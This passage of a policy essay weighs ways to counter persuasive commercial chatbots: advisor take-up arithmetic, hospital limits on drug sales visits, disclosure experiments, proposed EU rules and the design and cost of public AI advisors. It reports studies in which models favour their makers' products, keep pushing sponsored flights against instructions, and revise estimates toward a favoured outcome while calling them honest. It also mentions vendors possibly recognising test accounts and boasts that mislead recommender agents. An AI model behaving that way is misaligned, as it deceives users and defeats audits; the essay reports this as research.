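population offset ≈ take-up × offset among users

The DISARM interface, which displayed a chatbot's tactics and aims, offset 78% of the shift. If 5% of people used something equally effective, it would remove about 4% of the total shift (0.05 × 0.78).

The table below applies the same calculation to other levels of take-up, using offsets of 20%, 50% and 78%.

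| Take-up | Where a similar figure occurred | Offset among users 20% | 50% | 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Brokerage customers who accepted advice | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 30% | Rounds in which participants typed a long code | 6% | 15% | 23% |
| 65% | American doctors who used OpenEvidence in a month | 13% | 33% | 51% |
| 92% | Doctors who agreed to a pharmacist's visit | 18% | 46% | 72% |

If only 5% of people used an advisor, even a perfect one would remove only 5% of the shift. An advisor that offset 20% of the shift among its users would remove 13% if 65% of people used it. A public body with a limited budget should therefore usually try to get more people to use a decent advisor before perfecting the advice.

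The calculation counts people rather than the decisions they get advice on, so it can overstate take-up. A doctor who used OpenEvidence once in April counts towards the 65%, even if they made hundreds of decisions without it. If people consult an independent advisor for only one in four of the purchases that a sales AI tries to influence, take-up measured by decisions is a quarter of take-up measured by users.

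It also assumes that people who seek advice are as easy to steer as everyone else. If they aren't, the result needs another factor:

population offset = take-up × offset among users × (shift among users ÷ average shift)

Both shifts here are those that would occur without the counter-advisor. The 4% population offset falls to 2% if the people who seek advice are cautious and the persuader moves them only half as far as average. It rises to about 5% if they resemble the people who invested more in the fund experiment. A chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that group's share of correct choices by at least 38 percentage points, compared with 29 for all participants, even though the group had higher financial literacy on average. So although the more sophisticated customers in the German study accepted the offer of advice, people who seek advice may not be harder to persuade than average.

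The offset among users may also be smaller in practice than in an experiment. The 78% already includes participants who ignored DISARM's labels, but the participants were in a study and had the labels in front of them. If volunteers outside the laboratory heeded advice only half as often, the population offset at 5% take-up would again be about 2%. The German study suggests that this could happen, since most of the few customers who accepted the offer did not follow the advice.

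Finally, multiplying the offset among users by the take-up rate assumes that the seller doesn't respond. In the laptop example, an offset of one third among users and a take-up of 60% would give an average offset of 20%, but the sales AI's exaggeration cut it to 4%.

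## Restricting the persuader instead of answering it

A rule about what a commercial AI may do covers everyone who talks to that AI, including people who would never use a counter-advisor. Both approaches have precedents in medicine. While some health services were sending independent educators to doctors, some American teaching hospitals were making it harder for sales representatives to see doctors.

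### Teaching hospitals that limited sales visits

*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) examined 19 academic medical centres, in five states, that restricted sales visits from drug companies between 2006 and 2012. It compared changes in prescribing by 2,126 doctors at these centres with changes among 24,593 similar doctors whose workplaces had no such policy. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a patent expiring. The data covered 16 million prescriptions in eight classes of drug.

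Before the restrictions, a promoted drug made up an average of 19.3% of a doctor's prescriptions in its class. Afterwards its share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to its share among the comparison doctors (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), while the share of unpromoted drugs rose by 0.84 points.

Strictness seems to have mattered. Eleven of the centres limited both gifts and representatives' access to the building, and had a way to enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those eleven, but at only one of the other eight centres. If strictness made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. Staff also have to know the rules. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at two Californian universities could describe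 their institution's conflict-of-interest policy.

The fall of 1.67 points is smaller than the 4-point median in trials of academic detailing, but the two figures measure different things. Larkin and colleagues measured a drug's share of its class, averaged over all the doctors they studied at a centre, including any who had never met a representative. The trials mostly measured how often doctors followed a particular recommendation. A proportional comparison is fairer. A fall of 1.67 points from 19.3% is a cut of about 9%, close to the 10% cut in barnidipine prescribing six months after the Italian doctors' meetings.

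The 9% fall is also a rough estimate of how much the visits had been adding to prescribing. If the policies had stopped all visits, the fall would equal the visits' whole effect, and independent education that cut prescribing by 10% would have offset all of it. That is more hopeful than the earlier guess of a tenth to two fifths. But some visits probably continued under many of the policies, so their true effect was probably larger. Promotion may also matter more for a new drug like barnidipine than for the average promoted drug.

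The centres also chose their own policies, so those strict enough to turn representatives away may also have been encouraging their doctors to use generics. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a review, calls the link causal, but Larkin and colleagues describe only an association.

Restrictions can leave doctors less informed, because representatives do tell them about new drugs. Psychiatric News (2017) quotes an editorial in which Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley warned of possible risks in restricting contact with the industry without replacing the education it offers. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that doctors took up new medicines more slowly where organisations restricted marketing. Whether that delay is good or bad depends on whether the new medicine is an expensive copy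 of an old one or an improvement. Doctors also have a lot to keep up with, as Rome and colleagues count 188 new clinical guidelines in 2022 alone. A hospital that bars representatives therefore has more reason to invite academic detailers.

### Disclosure, the mildest restriction

Disclosure rules let advisors keep a conflict of interest if they reveal it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make advice worse. In their experiment, students guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, while their advisors could examine it closely and knew it held between $10 and $30.

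The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results in full.

| Advisor earned more for | Average advice | Average guess | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisors with a conflict of interest recommended $4 more when the guessers knew about the conflict. The gap between advice and guess grew by less than $2.50, so the guessers didn't discount enough to offset the extra bias. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because people tend to underestimate coins in jars and the inflated advice happened to correct for this. Individual guesses were more scattered than without disclosure, and the average error was $1.55 larger.

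Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors feel less guilty about slanting their advice once the client has been warned, and that they exaggerate because they expect the client to discount what they say. Similarly, in Liu and Sinchaisri's model, a sales AI overshoots to offset an expected second opinion. This can happen without guilt or cunning, since tuning a chatbot to maximise sales to customers who have seen a label will probably make it push harder.

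The finding about advisors has held up fairly well. In a second experiment in Cain's dissertation, advisors who gained from high guesses of house prices recommended an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, for houses that had sold for about $190,000. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined both explanations. A later replication with house prices again found more biased advice under disclosure, but little or no sign that the guessers became less accurate. They did earn less with disclosure when the replication data were combined with the original data.

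Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Disclosure helped when advisors had a reputation to protect and clients got feedback, when clients could punish bad advice, and when advisors worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that the experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Some advisors gave advice outside a range they knew contained the true value. A doctor with ties to a drug company, by contrast, often sincerely believes in the company's drug, and patients can't show that the belief is biased.

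Cain co-wrote the original studies, so this isn't a neutral review, but the objection seems right about doctors. It applies less to AI because a regulator could ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, with and without the sponsor's money, which nobody can do with a doctor. Disclosure might therefore work better for AI than for doctors, if someone runs the tests and punishes offenders.

Two other findings make disclosure look better for AI. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found that people who learn of an advisor's conflict of interest may trust the advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they feel obliged to satisfy the advisor's interests. That pressure may be weaker with a chatbot, which a customer can close without offending anyone. *Nothing to declare* (Medical Xpress, 2014) reports that disclosure leads advisors to avoid conflicts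 when they have the choice. A company that would be embarrassed to label a recommendation as paid for might likewise decide not to sell it.

Disclosure also helps more when people have someone else to ask. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the coin task online, using the average advice from the original experiment instead of live advisors. It measured error as the distance from what well-informed advisors with no conflict privately believed.

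| Advisors | Error without disclosure | Error with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One biased | $4.85 | $6.49 |
| One biased and one unbiased | $3.97 | $2.75 |

Disclosure raised the error by a third when people had only a biased advisor, but lowered it by almost a third when they also had an unbiased one. When the biased advisor disclosed the conflict, adding an unbiased advisor cut the error by 58%. (Robertson gives 53%, which doesn't match these averages.) But everyone got the second opinion automatically, and the simulated biased advisor couldn't exaggerate in response to it.

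Robertson also tested a conflict notice on unbiased advice. The error rose from $3.56 to $4.77 because people moved away from good advice. A rule that put the same warning on every chatbot could do similar harm.

### Stronger rules for commercial AI

A stronger rule would keep advertisements out of the answer. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) distinguishes static advertisements, which look the same to everyone and don't change the answer, from generative ones, where sponsored material goes into the model and shapes what it writes. With a generative advertisement, a new shoe company might pay for a chatbot to discuss its shoes alongside established brands.

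Wu and Bao would allow generative advertisements under certain conditions. One is that they must not make the answer much less useful:

U(answer with ads) ≥ α × U(answer without ads)

U is a score for an answer's usefulness. The answer with ads must score at least α times as high as the answer without ads, where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the answer without ads scores 80 and α is 0.9, the answer with ads must score at least 72. Someone has to choose α, and any value below 1 lets the operator trade away some of the user's interest for money.

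In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Goutbeek (2026) suggests banning paid influence within AI answers. No major provider was selling such influence in April 2026. Goutbeek thinks this is the right time for a ban because no company depends on the revenue yet, and voluntary promises tend to erode once a company does.

Goutbeek proposes the ban as a fallback. The main proposal is to keep all advertising, even when labelled and separate, off AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic support. A provider could show ads only if it demonstrated that its product doesn't respond to therapeutic concerns or simulate empathy. For a general assistant like ChatGPT, this would come close to a complete ban on ads, since people use the same product for shopping and for emotional support.

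One objection to banning ads is that they pay for free access. Goutbeek replies that AI therapy with real benefits should go through the health system as a medical device. That would not help someone who uses the free version for cooking and homework. Ads don't yet pay for much of that free access, but they would if ad revenue grew as OpenAI projects. A ban on ads only in sensitive conversations would be easier to defend.

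Companies can also find ways around a list of banned practices. A duty of loyalty would be more general, requiring an AI to put the user's interest ahead of its operator's whenever the two conflict. Goutbeek proposes a weaker duty of care for emotionally sensitive uses, which would forbid practices such as making users feel guilty for ending a conversation. A chatbot could satisfy a duty of care and still breach a duty of loyalty, for example by recommending a safe but overpriced kettle because its operator makes it.

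Requiring loyalty to the user makes more sense for assistants that claim to work for the user than for a shop's own chatbot, because customers don't expect a kettle company to recommend a rival's kettle. A regulator would also have to judge assistants by their behaviour rather than their instructions, since many models in the flight-booking experiment kept recommending sponsored flights after researchers told them to act only in the customer's interest.

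American law already imposes similar duties on some human advisors. Robertson notes that federal law forbids doctors from taking kickbacks for referring patients. Wu and Bao point to general American advertising rules that require companies to disclose digital ads clearly and have solid proof for health claims. Those rules would cover hidden ads and false claims, but they are less suited to a chatbot that makes only true statements and neglects the alternatives, as the e-book chatbots mostly did.

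European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. Goutbeek points out that switching to another brand is not in itself harmful, and that intent is hard to prove when a behaviour emerges from training.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act could fill this gap. In December 2023, the European Parliament asked for a law against addictive design and for action on "dark patterns", interfaces that manipulate users (European Parliament, *Digital Fairness Act*). The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026 (Digital Fairness Act newsletter, *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*). *Digital Fairness Act* (Europe.Table, 2025) reports that the public consultation showed broad support for binding rules. But Apple, Google and TikTok all argued that existing law already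 covers the problem (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*).

Parliament and the member states then have to debate and amend the proposal, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) expected it could enter into force by late 2027. It may not cover paid influence in AI answers, since much of the discussion has been about addictive design, dark patterns and influencers.

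### Detecting a breach

These rules would have little effect unless someone could detect breaches. Wu and Bao note that a model's answers vary with the user, the wording and chance, so an inspector may be unable to reproduce the answer a customer complained about. Goutbeek adds that some harmful behaviour may appear only after months of private conversation.

Repeated tests partly solve this problem. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain brand in 20% of conversations without sponsorship and in 30% with it. About 290 test conversations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If sponsorship raised the figure only to 25%, the test would need about 1,100 of each. Automated accounts could run these conversations cheaply. The test also needs an unsponsored version of the assistant, which only the operator has, but a law could require the operator to provide it.

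Wu and Bao also propose that operators record where each part of an answer came from. The system would fetch sponsored material separately, tag it and record which words were based on it. An auditor could then read the record rather than guess from the text. But the record would cover only material the operator supplies during the conversation, so it would miss a preference the operator had trained into the model.

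Goutbeek models the testing on Euro NCAP, a non-profit that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but after the Rover 100 got one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew it. Ratings for chatbots could put similar pressure on companies. However, a company might detect the test accounts and treat them better than ordinary customers, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests.

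### Rules compared with advice

The e-book experiment gives an estimate of how much a rule could gain by covering more conversations than a protective tool. Compared with no promotion, the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 41.2 percentage points. A neutral chatbot that only listed those books first raised it by 6.8 points. A ban on persuasion that still allowed paid ranking would therefore remove 83% of the shift wherever sellers obeyed it (1 − 6.8/41.2). If the sellers behind a tenth of conversations obeyed, the ban would remove about 8% of the total shift. A tool as effective as DISARM would remove half as much with 5% take-up.

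Some sellers would secretly break a ban. The chatbot that hid its aim still had about half the effect, so a ban that merely led sellers to hide their persuasion would offset only about half of the shift.

Rules also protect people who don't realise they need help. In Robertson's experiment, the participants with no advisor were the most confident and made the largest errors. People like this are unlikely to look for a second opinion.

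Independent advice has its own advantages over restriction. A public body can offer it without a new law or proof of wrongdoing, and people who enjoy a sponsored chatbot can keep using it. An advisor can also correct biases that nobody paid for, such as those a model picks up from marketing pages in its training data. And it can help people choose better than they would alone, as the chatbot that promoted the better fund did, while a ban that only removed the biased chatbot would give them no such help.

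Robertson gives another reason for caution about rules. Banning a bad product may harm the few people it suits, and companies tend to redesign their products to escape the ban. A ban on paid influence avoids the first problem, because the regulator needs to know who paid but not which kettle is best. But a company could still escape the ban by replacing payments with a "partnership", or by buying the kettle maker and promoting its own product.

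A government that could do only one of these things should probably ban paid influence in AI answers. A ban would cost little while few companies sell such influence, and it would reach everyone. Independent advice is better suited to the biases a ban would miss, including companies' promotion of their own products.

### Rules that would help an independent advisor

A government can both restrict the persuader and answer it, and some rules would make an independent advisor much more effective. DISARM worked as well as it did because it had inside information about the chatbot. A law could give outside monitors some of the same advantage by requiring operators to send Wu and Bao's tags for sponsored material to a monitor the user chooses.

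Wu and Bao suggest that, without such access, a user's software could ask the same question several times under different profiles and keep only the parts of the answer that stay the same. This would remove brands that target particular customers, but not a sponsor that the chatbot promotes to everyone.

Penalties for exaggeration would also help by making it costly for a sales AI to cancel out independent advice in the way Liu and Sinchaisri's model predicts.

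Rules could also lead more people to use independent advisors. Robertson notes that some American states require older homeowners to get independent advice before they take out a reverse mortgage, a loan against the value of their home. Governments could require the same before an AI sells someone a pension or a complicated insurance policy. Requiring advice would make no sense for small purchases such as a kettle, but governments could still require a shop's chatbot to show a link to an independent advisor before the customer pays.

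The advisor could help the regulator in return. If users agreed to share their conversations, the advisor could compare thousands of sales pitches and report which chatbots' recommendations had suddenly changed. The regulator would then know which companies to test first. It would still have to run the tests itself, since a new product or a price cut could also explain a change.

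## What an independent AI advisor would need

Several writers have proposed AI systems that would act on behalf of their users, and any of these could serve as a counter-advisor. The proposals differ mainly in who would build the system and how much it would do.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, call for "agent advocates", AI agents that users control and that act only in users' interests. They fear that people will otherwise end up with "platform agents", which companies such as Amazon and Google would run for their own benefit. They ask governments to provide computing power and capable models that no platform owns, to support open technical standards, and to stop platforms from shutting out rival agents.

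Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose "Public AI", models that public agencies would build and offer to everyone under public oversight. They make the proposal in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay on chatbot advertising.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes something narrower, "defensive systems" that attach notes to what other AIs write, flagging misleading statements and adding missing context. A law could require the notes, AI companies could adopt them as an industry standard, or a non-profit could offer them in a browser plug-in.

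Finnveden's *Project ideas* lists several projects meant to help people form accurate beliefs. They include tools that flag dishonest persuasion, a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to advise on policy, and an organisation that publishes AI-assisted research in enough detail for outsiders to check. The model for the last is GiveWell, which many people trust because it writes up its research openly.

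All four are arguments rather than trials, so the evidence for any particular design has to come mostly from experiments on other systems.

### Delivery at the moment of decision

An advisor that waits for people to ask will miss most of them, as the German brokerage found. It can instead send advice unprompted, like the computer alerts in the American trial on sleeping pills, but the advice has to arrive before people decide.

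For doctors, the obvious place for an advisor is their prescribing software. A health service that buys this software could require the supplier to show a note from the advisor whenever a doctor selects a drug with a cheaper or safer equivalent. The doctor could then ask the advisor questions, as they would a visiting pharmacist.

Shoppers have no equivalent. The closest is the browser or the phone, but its maker may not want to help. Google makes a leading browser, and Schneier on Security puts advertising at 80% to 90% of the company's revenue. A government might have to require browser makers to include an independent advisor or offer a choice of them.

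Turning the advisor on by default could matter more than improving its advice, because a mediocre advisor that many people use can offset more of the total effect of commercial persuasion than an excellent one that few people install.

People may soon find a default advisor annoying, though, and would learn to ignore one that raised false alarms as often as AI Watchdog did. The advisor could instead appear only in certain cases, for example before payments above $100 or for products whose quality varies a lot in independent tests. Tarsney finds selective notes more objectionable than notes on all AI content, because whoever chooses which statements to annotate can choose unfairly. Publishing the rules for when the advisor appears in advance would address much of that concern without putting a note on everything.

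### Access to the sales conversation

To answer a sales pitch, an advisor needs to know what the seller's chatbot said. It also needs prices, test results and a list of the alternatives.

An advisor running on the user's device can read whatever appears on the screen without the seller's help. Tarsney proposes two kinds of law that would give the advisor more information. "What prompt?" laws would require AI-generated content to carry a record of the instructions behind it, and "Which bot?" laws would require it to identify the exact model that produced it. People could look up both through a code attached to the content, so an advisor would know what the seller had told its chatbot to do. Tarsney expects such rules to be much harder to enforce if powerful models are widely available, since anyone could then run one without keeping records.

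Monitoring a user's conversations would greatly reduce their privacy. A conversation with a pharmacy's chatbot may reveal an illness, and a monitor has to read all of it. Kapoor and colleagues would run agents on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, but they expect running them on the user's hardware to remain technically infeasible for some time. As a compromise, a small model on the phone could follow the conversation and send only the product's name and the seller's claims to a larger model. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre reports that the makers of Apertus, Switzerland's publicly funded language model, have released 16 compact models for machines with limited resources (CSCS, 2026). Whether models that small can follow a sales pitch well enough is an open question.

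Shops can also block the advisor. Kapoor and colleagues expect platforms to restrict agent advocates however they can, and suggest that competition regulators forbid platforms from blocking AI agents' access to the screens people use, and perhaps require platforms to offer approved agents a direct data connection.

Shops have some fair reasons to refuse AI agents, such as fraud and the load automated visitors put on a website. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that would describe what an agent can do and identify someone responsible for its actions. But a credential would also tell the seller which customers have an advisor, so the seller's AI could exaggerate more to them. An agent that visits shops for the user may need a credential, but a monitor that only reads the user's screen doesn't need to be disclosed to the seller.

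### Independence of the money

An advisor can lose its independence through its funder, the people in charge or the model itself. Yearly public funding keeps sellers out but leaves the advisor vulnerable to budget cuts, as NPS and the Dutch drug bulletin found. Tarsney suggests a tax on the operators of the AI systems that the advisor oversees. This would make companies pay for some of the harm they cause, and the revenue would grow with the problem. But parliament could still divert the money, and the advisor would lose income if commercial AI shrank.

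Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, a general-purpose AI model that anyone may use, including commercially. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, call it the world's most advanced public AI model. It is a useful test of what public funding achieves, although it was not built as an advisor to counter commercial persuasion.

Apertus has some private funding as well as public funding. Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms provider, describes itself as the most notable of the contributing partners (Swisscom, 2025). This doesn't show that Apertus favours Swisscom, but anyone who used the model to compare phone contracts would have to disclose the link and test for bias.

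The public can use Apertus through a service that has a similar problem. Public AI, the non-profit that runs the service, names Amazon Web Services and Intel among its partners. Access is free for now because partners donate the computing, but Sanders and Schneier report that the service will explore ad-supported plans. A public model could therefore reach people through a service with the same conflict of interest as ChatGPT.

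### Independence of the model

If a public body rents a commercial model and tells it to be impartial, the model's answers may still favour the company that made it.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as file storage or translation, for which several companies sold comparable products. They measured bias as a difference between two shares:

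bias = share of choices that went to the maker's own services − the same share among unaffiliated models

The second share is necessary because any model may pick a popular service. Six of the ten models with a link to one of the sellers showed a significant bias, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest, at 18.8 percentage points. Its bias rose to 39.2 points when the models worked as agents and wrote ten files per task. Listing the alternatives in the instructions did not consistently reduce the bias.

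An early choice also tended to carry over to later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up about 90% of its choices in later files on unrelated tasks. A shopping agent that behaved this way might choose one company's phone and then keep choosing that company's accessories and subscriptions.

Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the bias is deliberate. A model might favour its maker's services because its training data contained more about them, though the effect on the user is the same. The experiment covered only software, so it can't show how large the bias would be for consumer goods.

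*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in advice. The researchers asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Many of the biases in the study were small. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results shouldn't be used to rank the companies.

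Reading a model's reasoning was a poor check for bias. In another of their tests, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, after learning that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until the number fell on the favoured side, while repeatedly describing the answer in their reasoning as honest and accurate.

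Users can't easily verify that an advisor is loyal, because they see one answer and can't see what it would have been if a different company had been involved. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raised the same difficulty against fellow philosopher Benjamin Lang's proposal for personalised AI advisors, arguing that powerful actors could use them to manipulate people. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026), Lang replies that a properly designed advisor would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could influence it only through the basic assumptions its designers gave it, such as what counts as evidence.

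Lang concedes that it is "a tricky epistemic challenge" to check that a real product is not "a Trojan horse for third-party values". A counter-advisor also can't use Lang's safeguard in full, because it has to look up prices and read sales pitches, and both give outsiders a way to influence it.

Institutions can check for favouritism in a way individual users can't, by asking the same question many times with the company names swapped, as Betley and colleagues did. An advisor can also hide the names from its own model, so that the model compares "kettle A" with "kettle B" on price and test results. This should remove most favouritism that depends on recognising a brand, but not a preference for features that only one brand has. Telling the model to rate fairly is less reliable. In one of Betley and colleagues' tests, that instruction removed the bias from Anthropic's coding agent but not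 from OpenAI's.

Inspectors can check a model more deeply when its weights and training data are public. *Distill to Detect* (2026) studies how an inspector with both the original and adapted versions of a model could tell whether the adaptation added a hidden preference. Kapoor and colleagues also favour open models because a company can change its strategy or terms of use, but can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

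Open and public models can still inherit commercial influence. The developers of Apertus trained it to follow a charter of Swiss civic principles by having another model score its answers. Sanders and Schneier report that this model was Qwen, from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Using a commercial model in training calls for care. In the 2025 paper *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, a model that learned from the output of a model that inserted advertisements began to insert them too, including in tasks it had not trained on. Scoring a model's answers influences it less directly than supplying them, and nobody has shown that Apertus favours Alibaba.

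Public funding doesn't remove ordinary biases either. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems.

### Competence

An independent advisor that gives bad advice may do more harm than a competent commercial one. Liip (2026), a Swiss digital agency, compared Apertus 1.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's commercial GPT-5.6 family, in a chatbot that answers questions about Zurich from the city's own web pages. In ordinary use, an automatic scoring system rated 59% of Apertus's answers as good, compared with 87% of Luna's. Apertus scored 0.56 and Luna 0.84 on how closely their answers stuck to the source documents.

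Some of that gap comes from other parts of the system. The Apertus version received half as much text from the city's pages and used a different search component, which sometimes retrieved old documents. In a smaller test where both versions answered the same 20 questions, they tied on 12. Even so, 0.56 is worrying for a service meant to correct other people's claims about medicines.

Apertus has become better at indicating when it can't answer a question. When Liip asked who Zurich's mayor was, version 1.0 gave an outdated name, while version 1.5 responded that the documents didn't contain the answer. Luna's correct answer was more helpful, but an AI advisor on drugs or pensions should indicate that it has no answer rather than guess.

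A model's training data goes out of date as new evidence appears. According to an interview that the Swiss software company ti&m published before Apertus 1.5 came out, Apertus relied on data up to spring 2024. An advisor that relied only on its training data would have no information about later drugs or safety warnings, so it needs a database that people keep up to date.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads of Apertus and at least 70 deployments outside the project. The canton of Ticino, for example, is moving to Apertus for translating administrative documents. But an engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus extensively, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at release. Version 2.0 is due in 2027. The developers don't aim to match the best commercial models, and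 an independent advisor may not need to, because it can rely on independent test results that sellers have no reason to include in their chatbots' answers.

Singapore's SEA-LION project shows how competence and independence can conflict. According to Sanders and Schneier, the project trained its early models from scratch but built later ones mostly by adapting models from Google and Alibaba. It has since adapted Apertus as well. A team building an advisor today could reasonably use the best model that passes the name-swapping tests, keep the advisor's evidence separate from the model, and make sure it can switch models later.

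CSCS says that researchers at EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical language models. An AI academic detailer could start from this framework, but it would need its own trial to measure its effect on prescribing.

The right outcome for shoppers is less obvious. Tarsney offers a standard that doesn't depend on an official's idea of a good choice. An AI misleads people if it moves their choices away from what they would endorse with all the available information and enough time to think. To test this, researchers would compare what people would endorse under those conditions with what they choose on their own and what they choose after hearing from the AI. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model this way would take thousands of hours of work, which is unrealistic for every sales chatbot,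 but a public body has only one advisor to test.

Finnveden suggests testing AI on questions whose answers it can't have seen. For example, a product-testing organisation could ask the advisor to rank new kettles before publishing its own results. The advisor would need the specifications that a shopper could find. If its ranking were no better than chance, it shouldn't recommend kettles yet.

### Resistance to the seller's response

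In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, a seller that can predict an advisor's advice can cancel out its effect. If the advisor runs on an open-weight AI model, the seller can easily predict the advice by downloading a copy and practising against it. Openness therefore makes an advisor easier to counter, even though it also lets outsiders check the advisor's loyalty.

Secrecy would be a bad solution because it would prevent those checks. It would be better for the advisor to use facts the seller doesn't have, such as the user's budget and what they already own, and to respond to the actual pitch. In the laptop example, the sales AI recommended $1,800 to get a buyer who had $900 in mind to spend $1,200. An advisor that had read the pitch could point out that the figure was far above what similar buyers need. If this halved the buyer's trust in the sales AI, spending would fall to

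(900 + 0.5 × 1,800 + 900) ÷ 2.5 = $1,080

The offset would then be 40% instead of zero. A seller that expected this would have to recommend $2,400, which more buyers would find suspicious.

Sellers can also try to persuade the advisor. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that adding a boast such as "Sold 50k+ units" to an option's description reduced the accuracy of models' choices by 18.5% to 24.5%, and that a prestigious affiliation reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by up to 32.5%. An advisor should therefore use one program to extract the factual claims from a sales pitch and another to compare the products, so that the second never reads the boasts.

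Companies may find it easiest to respond to an independent advisor by attacking its reputation. A shop's chatbot could say that the government's advisor is out of date or exists only to save public money, and this might be partly true. Finnveden recommends launching trustworthy services early, because a reputation takes a long time to build. It would also help if the advisor gave reasons that people could check in seconds, as they could with the hotel listings in the AI Watchdog experiment.

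### What one advisor would cost

Suppose a public body offers an advisor to 24,000 family doctors, as many as NPS served each year, and each doctor consults it 200 times a year. That makes 4.8 million consultations a year.

Sanders and Schneier assume commercial rates of about $6 to $10 an hour for the processors that trained Apertus. A consultation that used one such processor for a full minute would cost 10 to 17 cents. The estimates below use the higher figure.

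Evidence review is harder to price. An advisor that answers questions about every drug would need more reviewers than the Dutch drug bulletin had, so the estimate includes roughly three times the bulletin's subsidy. For evaluation, detecting a five-point bias on one prescribing decision takes about 2,200 test conversations. Testing 100 decisions four times a year would cost about $150,000, and two pharmacists to check the answers, at $160,000 each, would add $320,000. For outreach, the estimate includes one visit a year to each doctor, at the $232 calculated earlier for academic detailing.

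| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Model use, 4.8 million consultations | $0.8 million |
| Evidence review | $3.0 million |
| Evaluation | $0.5 million |
| Outreach, one visit per doctor | $5.6 million |
| Total | $9.9 million |

The total is about $410 per doctor, or $2 per consultation. The real figure would be higher because this leaves out software development, security, legal advice and the cost of idle processors. For comparison, having human educators visit each doctor twice a year would cost $11.1 million, not including any evidence review.

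AI therefore cuts the cost of each conversation to about a hundredth, but the whole programme is still not cheap because more than half the budget goes on getting doctors' attention, a cost AI does little to reduce. If the advisor came with the prescribing software and needed no visits, the total would fall to $4.3 million, or about $180 per doctor. Evidence review may also get cheaper as AI takes over more of the searching and summarising, but someone still has to decide what the advisor will recommend and answer for its mistakes.

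The choice of model hardly affects the budget. Liip paid roughly four times as much per token (the unit of text that models process) for Apertus as for GPT-5.6 Luna. At a quarter of the price, a commercial model would save the programme $0.6 million, or 6% of the total budget. That saving is a weak reason to accept a model whose loyalty is harder to check.

Training a new model would be expensive. Sanders and Schneier estimate that Apertus used $36 million to $100 million worth of computing, and about 20 researchers did substantial work on it for six months. But a public body that uses Apertus doesn't have to pay these training costs.

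Outreach to shoppers could be an even larger share of the cost. If an offer of advice costs $1 per person and 5% accept, recruiting each user costs $20, the same as 120 consultations. This recruiting cost is another reason to install the advisor by default.

Tarsney's tax could cover such a programme. OpenAI's ads were bringing in $1 billion a year by August 2026, so a 1% levy on them would raise $10 million a year. However, that revenue is worldwide, so a single country would need to set a higher rate or tax more companies.

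### State capture

A government that runs an advisor could misuse it. For example, a state that pays for medicines saves money when its advisor recommends cheaper ones, even to patients who would do better on expensive ones. An advisor that comments on what people read could also, in time, start commenting on politics.

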